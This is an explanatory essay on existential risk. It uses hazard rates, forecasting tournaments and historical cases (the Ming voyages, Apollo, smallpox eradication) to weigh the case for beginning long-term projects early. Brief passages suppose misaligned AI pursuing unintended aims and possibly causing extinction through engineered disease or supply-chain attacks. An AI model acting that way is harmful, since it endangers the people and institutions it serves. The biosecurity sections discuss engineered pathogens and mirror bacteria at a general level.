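# Existential risk and the argument for acting before a window of opportunity closes

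## Existential catastrophes and long-term projects

Suppose several countries set out to build a town on Mars that can eventually survive without supplies from Earth, and the work needs a hundred years of regular flights. A war in the sixtieth year that destroyed the launch sites and the factories supporting them would end the project, even if most people on Earth lived through it.

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will lose its long-term potential, for instance by dying out. The philosophers and forecasters who study such risks also study lesser disasters, and people often cite both as reasons to act soon. Some projects take longer than a generation, such as settling another planet, eradicating a disease or bringing advanced AI under reliable control. A pandemic, a war, an economic collapse or misaligned AI (an AI system that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend) could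 end such a project for good. According to this argument, those who care about the project should therefore begin while they still can. Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, has urged this for Mars. The argument's strength depends partly on what a disaster would destroy and how likely it is.

### Global and existential catastrophes

A global catastrophe is an event that seriously harms humanity worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. Researchers set very different thresholds for it. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, asked seven of its members about events that directly kill more than a million people in a year. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, counts only events that kill more than a tenth of humanity, currently about 800 million people, within five years. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*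 that it is unclear whether anything in recorded history met that threshold. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's population, but over decades. The World Economic Forum surveyed 1,490 risk specialists and, according to the broadcaster KTVZ, published the results without defining "global catastrophe".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who brought the term "existential risk" into use in 2002, applies it to threats that would cause the early extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically destroy its potential to develop in desirable ways. *The Precipice* (Ord 2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and distinguishes three forms. The first is extinction. The second is an unrecoverable collapse, in which people survive but lose industrial civilisation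 and their descendants never rebuild it. The third is an irreversible bad state, such as a worldwide tyranny that no later generation could overthrow.

Both definitions depend mainly on permanence. The tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe even if billions of people were alive and well fed under it. Ord excludes "new dark ages", however terrible, so a disaster that killed half of humanity and set industry back three centuries would not qualify if the survivors' descendants recovered. The requirement of permanence makes the second and third forms hard to identify even after the fact, because people living fifty years after a collapse could not know whether recovery was late or would never come.

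### How projects end

A long-term project is one that needs decades or more of continued effort before it succeeds or can sustain itself. Until then it relies on particular factories, specialists and budgets, and a disaster can remove those while leaving humanity's prospects intact.

The Cuban Missile Crisis could have ended a long-term project, the American Moon programme, without causing an existential catastrophe. Ord recounts how, on 27 October 1962, American warships dropped warning charges around the Soviet submarine B-59, whose crew had lost radio contact and did not know whether war had begun. The captain ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. Their agreement would have been enough on the other three submarines in the group, but B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. Ord thinks that a strike would most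 likely have led to full-scale nuclear war. The Moon programme, then in its second year, could hardly have continued through such a war, but the war might well not have been existential. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk of February 2024, Ord says that there is no known scientific pathway from all-out war with present arsenals to human extinction, and no solid account of how such a war would permanently end civilisation. He worries that arsenals will now grow. Covid-19 was a smaller catastrophe. By Ord's figure it may have killed more than 25 million people, and he does not class it as an existential risk.

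Long-term projects can also fail without a catastrophe. The MacArthur Foundation once provided about 45% of all funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, a field that had helped to persuade the US government to create the New START treaty with Russia. Ord reports that when the foundation withdrew, experts had to leave for other careers at a time when they were needed more than they had been in three decades. Starting earlier would not have protected this work, because a long-term project needs funding for as long as it runs.

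A long-term project can also succeed despite an existential catastrophe. If a bad regime took permanent control, a Mars town might still flourish as the regime's possession, but its builders would have completed their project in a world that had lost most of what made the project worth having.

### The hazard rate

Forecasters usually state a risk as a total over some period, such as "1% by 2100". For a project that needs many consecutive years of luck, the more useful quantity is the hazard rate: the probability per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate *h* stays the same from year to year, the chance of getting through *T* years without the event is

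(1 − *h*)^*T*, which is close to e^(−*hT*) when *h* is small.

At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.999^100, or about 90%. At 1% a year, it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of survival falls to one half after roughly 690 years in the first case and 69 in the second.

Ten years without the event are only weak evidence about which of the two rates is correct, because such a decade has a probability of 99% at the lower rate and 90% at the higher one. Over the century that the project needs, the probability of avoiding the event is about 90% at the lower rate but just over a third at the higher one, so the project is a good bet only at the lower rate.

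When several independent threats could each end a project, their hazard rates approximately add up. A hypothetical programme that faces a 0.1% annual chance of a ruinous war and a 1% annual chance that its sponsors give up has a 33% chance of lasting a century. Abolishing war would raise that only to 37%, whereas a permanent endowment that removed the risk of losing sponsors would raise it to 90%. A planner who looks only at catastrophes can easily miss the larger hazard.

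Real hazard rates change over time. According to the "time of perils" hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will fall very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. When the rate changes, the chance of surviving a period of several years is the product of the chances of surviving each year.

### What forecasters have estimated

Ord's figures, the best-known estimates of existential risk, are his own best guesses for the hundred years to 2120, mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten. In 2024 he declined to issue new numbers because none had changed enough, but he described how the risks had shifted. He thought climate risk had fallen, because the worst emissions pathway no longer looked plausible and climate scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming. He thought nuclear risk had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. For pandemics and AI, he saw large changes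 with no clear net direction.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to replace one person's judgement with a structured contest, and published the results in 2023. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the findings on disease with the institute, reports that the participants were 89 superforecasters, meaning people with a record of accurate short-range prediction, and 80 experts, of whom 14 specialised in biological risk. Participants first forecast alone, then argued in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for questions beyond 2030 they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for correctly predicting other participants' answers. They put the questions on catastrophic and extinction-level disease in a separate survey, rather than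 in the team discussions, because they feared that participants would generate dangerous ideas.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) partly updates earlier forecasts. In May and June 2026, AI experts and superforecasters answered questions about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. They considered two scenarios: slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

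| Threat | Ord, 2020: existential catastrophe within a century (his 2024 revision) | Tournament experts: extinction by 2100 | Tournament superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Tournament superforecasters: over 10% of people dead within five years, by 2100 | Experts in 2026, given rapid AI progress: over 10% dead within five years, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% (mixed) | 3% | 0.38% | 2.13% | 10% |
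| Pathogens, engineered and natural | 3.3% (mixed) | 1.01% | 0.012% | 1.8% | – |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% (up) | 0.55% | 0.074% | 4% | – |
| Climate change | 0.1% (down) | – | – | – | – |
| Natural events such as asteroid strikes | 0.01% | – | 0.0043% | 0.05% | – |
| All causes | 17% | 6% | 1% | 9% | 15% |

All the figures except Ord's are group medians. Most of the superforecasters' numbers come from Rose Hadshar, who reported on AI risk with the institute. The experts' figure for nuclear war comes from the summary by Wash Park Prophet (2023). Ord's total is larger than the sum of his rows because it includes threats that aren't in the table.

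The columns measure different things. The tournament counted a fall below 5,000 living people as extinction. Ord's category also includes collapse and irreversible bad states, and it covers a period twenty years longer, so his numbers should be higher. For nuclear war, however, they are lower than the experts', and the difference in definitions cannot explain why.

The ranking of threats also depends on how severe a catastrophe is being considered. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. They also thought natural pathogens were slightly more likely than engineered ones to kill a tenth of humanity (1% against 0.8%), but much less likely to cause extinction. The estimates for killing a tenth of humanity are more relevant to someone planning a Mars town, and even that threshold is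 probably too high, since a war could destroy a space industry with far fewer deaths.

The superforecasters' median of 9% is equivalent to a hazard rate of about 0.12% a year, and the experts' median of 20% to about 0.29%. If those rates persisted, a century-long project would have an 89% chance of avoiding any disaster of that size at the superforecasters' rate and a 75% chance at the experts' rate. A constant rate fits the superforecasters' nuclear forecasts better than their AI forecasts. Their nuclear forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 imply a fairly steady 0.04% to 0.07% a year, while their AI forecasts imply about 0.001% a year up to 2030 and nearly thirty times as much over the following two decades.

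### Why the forecasters disagree

Part of the dispute over AI was about how it could cause extinction. Sceptics in the tournament stressed the logistics of killing everyone, including millions of people in remote places whom an AI system would have little reason to pursue. Others replied that there were many possible routes, from engineered disease to attacks on supply chains, and that an AI might need to succeed only once. Disagreement about timing accounted for only part of the gap between the forecasts. Hadshar reports that a survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters who replied put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, up from 0.225%, and the experts put it at 6%, up from 2%. The experts' figure was still six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine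 times before.

The make-up of the groups probably explains some of the rest. The organisers recruited experts partly through bodies that work on existential risk. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quoted the full report as saying that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about these risks is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also quoted dropout rates of 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war, which seems to reflect a general disposition more than knowledge of each field.

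Participants were paid to argue for four months, but few changed their minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less puzzling if they were trying to confirm their views on questions where embarrassing feedback was remote. In support of the second explanation, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others were.

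Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good stand-ins for distant outcomes are hard to find. Individual forecasts also varied widely around the medians. According to a comment on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the middle 90% of tournament answers on extinction through AI ran from about one in a million to 37%. The experts' figure for pathogens is the median of seven people's answers. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. Specialists' estimates would presumably change less, but nobody had run the same test on them.

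Short-range results so far give little ground for choosing between the experts' 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and the superforecasters' 1%, or between hazard rates of about 0.08% and 0.013% a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 tournament questions that had come due and found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. That favours the experts on the speed of AI progress, though a forecast of extinction needs many further steps. Across all participants, short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-range risk.

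## What makes an opportunity a closing window

A coming disaster, even a certain one, is a reason to begin a project early only if it would end a chance that exists today and would not come back. A window of opportunity is a period in which people can carry out a project, and after which they cannot, or can do so only with far more money or effort. The event that ends the period is a closing event. It may be a war that destroys the necessary industry, an election, or the death of a sponsor.

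### The conditions that keep a window open

A large project usually depends on five conditions. People have to know how to do the work, factories have to be able to make the equipment, someone has to pay, those in power have to want the project or at least allow it, and the metals, fuel and sites have to be within reach. The window stays open until one of these conditions fails.

Reopening a window is harder than closing it, because every missing condition has to return, and the slowest to return determines how long reopening takes. A parliament that cuts off funding for a rocket programme for a year can restore the programme with a vote. After thirty years, the engineers have retired and the suppliers have gone out of business, so the same vote only begins a long reconstruction.

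The window also has to stay open until the work is finished. Suppose a project takes thirty years and everyone knows that its window will close in forty. The builders can wait ten years at no risk, but if they wait eleven, they will not finish in time.

Suppose instead that the window has a 1% chance of closing each year. The project has a 74% chance of finishing if it begins now and a 67% chance if it begins in ten years. Each year of delay removes about a hundredth of the remaining chance, and people never reach a deadline that forces them to act.

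### Windows that return and windows that do not

The launch opportunity to Mars has a known closing date and always returns. A spacecraft can make the trip with a reasonable amount of fuel only when the two planets are suitably placed. Earth circles the Sun in about 365.25 days and Mars in about 687, so the same arrangement recurs every

1 / (1/365.25 − 1/687) ≈ 780 days,

or about 26 months. A crew that misses one opportunity can look up the next in a table.

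Launch windows to Mars recur about every 26 months, but the ability to send people there at all depends on rockets, budgets and governments. That ability could disappear in any year, for a decade or for good. People usually call both "windows", so a speaker who switches between the two meanings can make a 26-month delay sound like a last chance.

Some windows close permanently on a known date, as when archaeologists must excavate a valley before a dam floods it. Others close permanently without notice. In *Space Exploration*, the science writer Paul Gilster (2012) reports that the astrophysicist Richard Gott, who wants space colonies as insurance against disasters on Earth, compares them to copies of Sophocles' plays stored outside the library of Alexandria, which eventually burned. Only seven of Sophocles' 120 plays survive, though anyone with a scribe could have saved a lost play while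 a copy still existed.

### The argument in five premises

The argument for acting before a window closes needs five premises:

1. The project is feasible now.
2. A closing event is likely enough to matter.
3. After that event the window would not reopen, or not in time.
4. Starting now has good enough prospects.
5. Starting now does not itself add more danger than it removes.

Therefore, start now.

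A project cannot be started before it is feasible. A king in 1400 who feared that plague would destroy his realm could not have founded a town on Mars, even if his fear was justified. He could have paid astronomers, and the argument might then have applied to astronomy, which had its own prospects and its own window. It is easy to overestimate how feasible a project is. A commenter on Gilster's article recalled that planners had promised the first Mars landings for the 1980s, then the 1990s, and then the following century.

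If no event is likely to close the window, the project may be just as worthwhile, but there is little reason to do it this decade rather than the next. If the chance of such an event is 0.01% a year, waiting ten years reduces the chance of success by about 0.1%.

If the window would reopen in time, missing it only causes a delay. What counts as "in time" depends on the purpose. A Mars town meant as a refuge has to exist before the disaster, whereas a telescope on the far side of the Moon would be about as useful in 2150 as in 2050.

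The fourth premise, on prospects, is in tension with the second because the danger that makes a project urgent also makes it less likely to finish. The table shows, for four hazard rates, the chance that a thirty-year project finishes before its window closes.

| Hazard rate per year | Start now | Start in ten years | Gain from starting now (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 96% | 1 |
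| 1% | 74% | 67% | 7 |
| 3% | 40% | 30% | 11 |
| 10% | 4% | 1% | 3 |

The gain is largest at a hazard rate of just under 3%. At 0.1% there is little need to hurry, and at 10% the project will almost certainly fail whenever it begins. Beyond a certain point, therefore, describing greater dangers weakens the case for haste. These calculations assume that a closed window never reopens, that a finished project is safe from the closing event, and that nobody learns anything useful by waiting. What counts as "good enough" also depends on cost, since the money and people could be used for something else.

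Finally, an early start can cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. A laboratory that bred dangerous viruses to develop vaccines before the next pandemic might cause that pandemic through a leak. Haste would be a mistake even if the project were feasible, urgent and likely to succeed.

### The Ming voyages

Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming emperors of China sent fleets into the Indian Ocean under the admiral Zheng He. The first had 317 ships, according to Macmillan's *Zheng He's Voyages*, and each expedition carried between 20,000 and 32,000 men. The voyages then stopped, and Gilster cites the fleet's return to China, along with the end of pyramid-building in Egypt, as evidence that societies do not always follow up a wave of technology.

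Historians disagree about what the voyages were for, and so about what China gave up. Joseph Needham, the historian of Chinese science, described a peaceful navy that paid friendly visits to foreign ports. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Ming Voyages* summarises a reply by the historian Robert Finlay, who holds that Zheng He was not an explorer in any significant sense and that the emperor he served had no interest in discovery. Geoff Wade (2004), in *The Zheng He Voyages*, regards the expeditions as military and thinks their purpose was to control ports and shipping lanes. He estimates that soldiers made up perhaps 26,000 of the 28,000 men on some of them, and describes Zheng He invading a royal city in Sri Lanka and taking its king to China by force in 1411. If Finlay and Wade are right, the voyages are a poor example of a lost age of exploration, although they still show how a state can lose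 a capability.

*The Cessation of Zheng He's Voyages and the Beginning of Private Sailings* (Yiu Siu, 2023) attributes the end of the voyages to a struggle over money. The Yongle emperor funded the fleets from taxes that his officials collected, but he left the proceeds to palace eunuchs, so the officials received none of the income. When lightning burned down three new palace halls in 1421, the officials persuaded him to suspend the voyages. He imprisoned his critics and ordered a new voyage in 1424, but died within months. His son cancelled it, and his grandson sent out the seventh and last expedition in 1431.

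In 1435 the throne passed to a boy of eight, and the officials who governed for him made sure that overseas voyages could not resume just because a ruler wanted them. They abolished the command of seagoing ships, broke up the vessels or rebuilt them as boats unfit for deep water, moved the crews to river transport and stopped the manufacture of goods for export. The boy grew up to favour overseas missions, but the Mongols captured him in 1449 and the defence of the northern border took priority. When a later emperor asked about new voyages, senior officials ordered the destruction of the fleet's records.

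Political support for the voyages disappeared twice between 1421 and 1430 and returned both times. An emperor could revive them by decree while the ships and crews still existed. After 1435, officials dismantled the industry, withdrew the money, and eventually eliminated much of the knowledge, and no later emperor managed to restart them.

Scholars still disagree about how far expense drove the decision. Wade lists it among the causes, together with Yongle's death and the ministers' long opposition. Siu replies that the voyages brought in more than they cost, and estimates that the court made a gross profit of 700 to 1,900 per cent on the pepper it resold. That estimate covers only pepper and comes from Siu's own unpublished work. Even if it is correct, a profit that went only to the emperor gave his officials no reason to keep the fleet. Siu also accepts that other causes contributed, including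 the Mongol threat and the suppression of piracy.

An earlier start would not have saved the voyages, which had been running on and off for 28 years when they ended, just as it would not have saved the nuclear work that the MacArthur Foundation stopped funding. The window closed for state fleets but stayed open for Chinese merchant ships. Private merchants began to fill the gap in the late 1430s, at first as smugglers and often with help from local officials, and the court legalised private overseas trade in 1567. *Oceans of History, Seas of Change*, a review of research on the period, describes far-reaching commercial networks between Ming China and the rest of East Asia.

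### The end of Apollo and the return to the Moon

The last people to walk on the Moon left in December 1972. The United States had beaten the Soviet Union there, and its government stopped the flights to spend the money on other things, not because of a disaster. The country later lost the factories and the skills, as China had.

The window has since partly reopened. In April 2026 the Artemis II mission took a crew around the Moon, the first such flight since Apollo 17, according to Discover Magazine's *Major Changes to NASA's Artemis III and Artemis IV Missions* (2026). The next mission, Artemis III, was meant to land a crew, but in February 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, changed it to a rehearsal in Earth orbit. According to an update of 23 October (NASA, 2026), four astronauts will spend about two weeks there in 2027 and dock with test versions of two lunar landers, one from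 Blue Origin and one from SpaceX. Artemis IV is due to land a crew in 2028.

That date depends mainly on the landers and the spacesuits. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III* (2026) reports that NASA hired SpaceX in 2021 to build a lander for launch in 2024. SpaceX's and Blue Origin's designs both require transferring extremely cold propellant between spacecraft, which nobody had demonstrated by May 2026. *When will SpaceX and Blue Origin fly to the moon?* (2026) reports that in October each company still had more than a dozen tests and milestones to complete, and the plans included refuelling in orbit and uncrewed landings.

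In June, Lori Glaze, who heads NASA's exploration programmes, described part of the work as trying to "bring back that capability", according to MeriTalk's *NASA Targets Artemis III Launch Next Year* (2026). NASA also says that its own engineers redesigned, built and tested a critical fuel-line component in five months, for about a tenth of what an outside supplier once quoted. The example comes from the agency's own publicity, but it suggests that some skills return quickly when the institution that once had them still exists.

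If Artemis IV keeps to its schedule, the gap between crewed Moon landings will be more than 55 years. That is too long for someone who was 35 when Apollo ended and would be about 90 at the next landing, but it is short for anyone who cares about the next thousand years. Apollo is therefore weak support for the premise that lost opportunities stay lost. However, conditions were favourable for a return to the Moon. The United States kept its universities and aerospace industry and grew much richer, and a rival Chinese programme helped revive its political will. A country recovering from a nuclear war would have few of these advantages.

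### Smallpox and HIV

People eradicated smallpox before conditions changed. The major form of the disease killed about 30% of those who caught it. The World Health Organization began a worldwide vaccination campaign in 1967, the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the organisation declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. *EPIPOX*, a study of poxviruses, notes that smallpox was easier to eradicate because it had no animal reservoir.

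The global HIV epidemic, which became apparent in 1981, could have made smallpox vaccination more dangerous, because the vaccine contained live vaccinia, a relative of the smallpox virus that a weakened immune system may fail to contain. *Human Monkeypox* lists progressive vaccinia, a rare and sometimes fatal condition that destroys skin and tissue, among the dangers for people with weakened immunity. *Modified Vaccinia Virus Ankara as a Viral Vector for Vaccine Candidates* reports about a thousand complications and one death per million first vaccinations in the United States, and links the complications largely to weakened immunity. Vaccinated people also sometimes passed the virus to those close to them, so a neighbour's vaccination could have endangered a person with HIV.

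Widespread HIV would therefore have made the campaign more dangerous, but it is less clear that it would have made eradication impossible. Monkeypox offers a partial test, since the smallpox vaccine also protects against it. *Human Monkeypox* reports that the incidence in one district of the Democratic Republic of the Congo rose twentyfold between the 1980s and 2006–07, and that more than 90% of the patients had been born after smallpox vaccination ended. Even so, countries where monkeypox is endemic did not use the vaccine. The review attributes this to the vaccine's cost, the risks of a live virus, and its unknown effects on people with weakened immunity, in a region with 71% of the world's HIV burden. The comparison is imperfect because monkeypox is much less deadly than smallpox was, and people accept less risk from a vaccine against a milder disease.

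A rough calculation suggests that the difficulty would have been greatest near the end of the campaign. Suppose, for illustration, that HIV raised the vaccine's death rate a thousandfold, to one in a thousand. An infected person would still have been safer with the vaccine if their chance of catching the major form of smallpox was above one in 300. Many people faced a risk that high early in the campaign, but few did near the end, when cases had become rare. Health workers would then have had to ask people with HIV to accept a danger mainly for the benefit of others.

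HIV was already spreading in Africa throughout the smallpox eradication campaign, which ended before infection became common, so the usual summary that eradication came just before HIV needs correcting. *Significantly reduced CCR5-tropic HIV-1 replication in vitro in cells from subjects* cites estimates that the main type of HIV arose around 1931 and began to spread exponentially in the mid to late 1950s. The campaigners could not have hurried because of HIV, since nobody had identified it. Their success supports finishing early as protection against unknown threats, but it is not evidence that anyone can foresee a particular one.

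The relationship between the vaccine and HIV may also be more complicated than the standard story suggests. The same study found that HIV multiplied less well in cells from vaccinated people. *Does smallpox vaccination modify HIV disease progression among ART-naive people* mentions earlier research in African populations that associated vaccination with lower mortality. Cell cultures and observational studies are weak grounds for expecting protection, however. The paper also reports that newer smallpox vaccines appear safer and may suit people with HIV. If the campaign had stalled in the 1980s, doctors might have been able to resume it decades later with a better vaccine, but only after many more people had died of smallpox.

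### The problem of hindsight

Apollo and the Ming fleets are famous partly because they stopped. People remember warnings that came true and forget most of the others. Suppose experts issue a hundred warnings that a window is about to close, and ten prove correct. If later writers mention all ten but only two of the ninety false alarms, their readers will conclude that such warnings are right 83% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

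Gilster's article may itself turn out to be a false alarm. In May 2012, influenced by Gott's forecast that human spaceflight might not last much longer, he thought the window might already be closing. Fourteen years later, a crew has flown around the Moon. But it is too early to judge his warning, because he was thinking of the next four or five decades.

Even a real closure is easier to recognise afterwards. In 1424 a new emperor promised in his first decree to end the Ming voyages, but another fleet sailed less than seven years later. When the orders of 1435 ended the voyages for good, they may have looked like another pause.

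People can also undercount closed windows, because one that closes before anyone has tried to use it leaves no abandoned fleet or rocket to remind them of what they missed. To estimate how often windows close, a researcher would have to collect warnings before their outcomes were known and look for closures that nobody had predicted, as was nearly the case with HIV.

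## How a pandemic or a nuclear war could end a project

HIV surprised the smallpox campaigners, but planners have expected another great pandemic and feared a nuclear war for decades. Either could end a long-term project even if most of humanity survived, by killing the few people with the necessary skills, cutting off supplies, diverting money, ending cooperation between states or turning the public against the technology.

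### What a pandemic does to a project

Suppose that a disease kills 3% of adults at random and that a project depends on 20 people, each the only person who can do some part of the work. The chance that at least one of them dies is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%. If five people can do each part, the chance that all five die for any part falls to about one in two million. The real danger is greater because colleagues infect one another, but training deputies still removes most of it.

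Supplies are harder to protect, because a project rarely controls the factories it depends on. Sickness and closed borders may stop a supplier for only six weeks, but if the missing part was due to fly to Mars, the stoppage can delay the flight by 26 months, until the next launch window.

Ord had expected an obvious common danger to unite people, and Covid-19 did so for a few months, before the response split along existing national and political lines. Many biosecurity specialists had expected governments to overspend on defences against the next pandemic and then lose interest, but he found British spending disappointing from the start and American spending worse. Governments that have just borrowed heavily to support households and firms are likely to spend even less on projects unrelated to disease. Covid did greatly accelerate vaccine development. Experts had predicted that a vaccine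 would take at least two years, and several were ready within one.

Public rejection can take longer. In gain-of-function research, virologists make pathogens more transmissible or more deadly in order to study them. Ord reports that credible investigations are about evenly split on whether Covid escaped from a laboratory, and in 2024 he was surprised that such research was continuing much as before. The American government has since restricted it. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that a presidential order led agencies to suspend 40 projects in 2025. A White House policy of July 2026 then barred federal money for seven kinds of experiment, including work that could help a pathogen spread or evade immunity.

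About half of the suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy will deter research on infectious disease generally. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, says it could be either too lax or too strict. A suspected accident in one field can therefore cause a neighbouring field to lose funding, even if investigators never establish that the accident happened.

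### How often severe epidemics occur

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) used historical records to estimate how often severe epidemics occur. They measured an epidemic's intensity as its deaths per year divided by the world's population. Their data covered 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, with death tolls and durations for 182 of them. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and effective treatments had changed how outbreaks end.

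They assumed that the distribution of epidemic intensities stays the same over time while the number of epidemics per year changes. If *P*(*i*) is the probability that a single epidemic stays at or below intensity *i*, then the probability that all *n* epidemics in a year do so is *P*(*i*)^*n*. They estimated the present-day probability by averaging this value over 2000 to 2019, using the number of epidemics recorded each year.

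For severe epidemics, the probability of exceeding an intensity *i* is roughly proportional to *i*^(−0.71), so doubling *i* lowers that probability by only about 39%. Extreme epidemics are rare, but much more common than they would be if intensities followed a bell curve.

| Event | Deaths per 1,000 people per year | Average interval at present | Chance within 30 years | Chance within 100 years |
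|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid, by officially reported deaths | 0.33 | 59 years | 40% | 82% |
| Covid without lockdowns and other restrictions | 2.63 | 209 years | 13% | 38% |
| Influenza of 1918–20 | 5.7 | 400 years | 7% | 22% |
| The same influenza, if new diseases emerged three times as often | 5.7 | 127 years | 21% | 55% |

The chances in the last two columns are calculated from the intervals, assuming a constant hazard rate. Marani and colleagues' best-known result, a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like Covid in one's lifetime, applies to a pandemic eight times as deadly as Covid's official death count indicates. Since that count missed many deaths, the interval for a pandemic as deadly as Covid actually was is probably longer than 59 years. The tripling in the last row is a scenario based on evidence that environmental change is bringing people into contact with more animal diseases.

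These intervals are closer to how often epidemics interrupt projects than to how often they end them for good. Neither Covid nor the influenza of 1918 permanently destroyed a major industry. A three-year epidemic that killed a tenth of humanity would have to kill about 33 people per thousand a year, nearly six times the rate in 1918. Extending the curve that far is speculative, but it gives an average interval of roughly 1,400 years, or about a 5% chance between 2022 and 2100. The superforecasters estimated 1% for natural pathogens. They may have been allowing for modern medicine, whose effects the historical data were chosen to exclude.

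### Engineered pathogens

Four centuries of natural epidemics are a poor guide to the pathogens people could make. Natural selection favours germs that spread, and people who are quickly killed or disabled infect fewer others. A designer could aim for a combination that evolution would rarely produce, such as high lethality after a long infectious period without symptoms. An attacker could also release a pathogen in many cities at once, leaving no unaffected region to send help.

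Ord worries partly that, as more people gain the skills to cause a catastrophic pandemic, one of the very few who want to will be among them. If one person in ten million would try, the expected number of attackers is 0.001 among 10,000 capable people and 0.1 among a million. New techniques soon reach less skilled people with simpler laboratories, and Ord expects AI language models to speed this up unless developers remove the relevant abilities. A pandemic could also start by accident, and he thinks the record of laboratory escapes is much worse than people realise.

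Some defences work against pathogens that nobody has seen before. Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in a patient's sample or in waste water and look for an unfamiliar sequence that is multiplying. Filters and germicidal ultraviolet light can clean the air in shared buildings. Ord favours these defences partly because they require little of the public and don't help an attacker. With them, a pandemic would also interrupt other work for less time.

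### Mirror-image bacteria

In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, December 2024), 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. The molecules of these bacteria would be mirror images of those in all known life. Many biological molecules come in two forms that differ like a left and a right glove. Life uses right-handed building blocks for DNA and left-handed ones for proteins, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse everything at once, but scientists might eventually do so in a laboratory. Chemists can already make large mirror proteins, and other researchers are trying to assemble ordinary cells from non-living parts.

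The danger would come from several failures of fit:

- A mirror bacterium could feed on nutrients that have no handedness. Ordinary *E. coli* can grow on these alone.
- Bacteria regularly leak into the body through small injuries and the lining of the gut, and the immune system normally clears them. It relies on molecules that fit together, and experiments have found that mirror proteins resist the cutting that precedes an antibody response.
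- In soil and water, the viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect it, and many other predators might be unable to digest it.

Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They doubted that containment would work for long. Researchers could make the bacteria dependent on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but evolution or a moderately skilled person could remove that dependence. Medicines might protect some people, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems. The benefits looked small by comparison, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell. Several members of the group had hoped to build such a cell, and most doubted the danger at first.

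They thought the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away. Two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that it could take 10 to 30 years, and that they knew of no scientist still pursuing it. After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against making it unless research convincingly rules out severe risks.

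Participants in a September 2025 workshop agreed less about the science. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), they held widely differing views on how the immune system would respond and whether the bacteria could compete for food in the wild. Some thought natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a self-replicating mirror organism. The chemist Neal Devaraj and others stressed how hard it is to build even an ordinary ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, from scratch. Andrew Ellington suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line because it could open a route to self-replication, while Joel Schneider pointed out that large obstacles might remain after that step. The workshop was not wholly independent of the original warning, because it was requested by a non-profit that promotes discussion of these risks and is advised by 11 of the 2024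 article's co-authors.

Official bodies have mostly accepted the case for caution. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) repeats the estimate that mirror life is at least a decade away and calls that time a window of opportunity for prevention. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus. The American policy of July 2026 also covers mirror organisms, in a footnote that Wain-Hobson welcomed in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. The policy withholds federal money but does not make the work a crime, and 虎嗅网 reported in September that no government had yet outlawed it.

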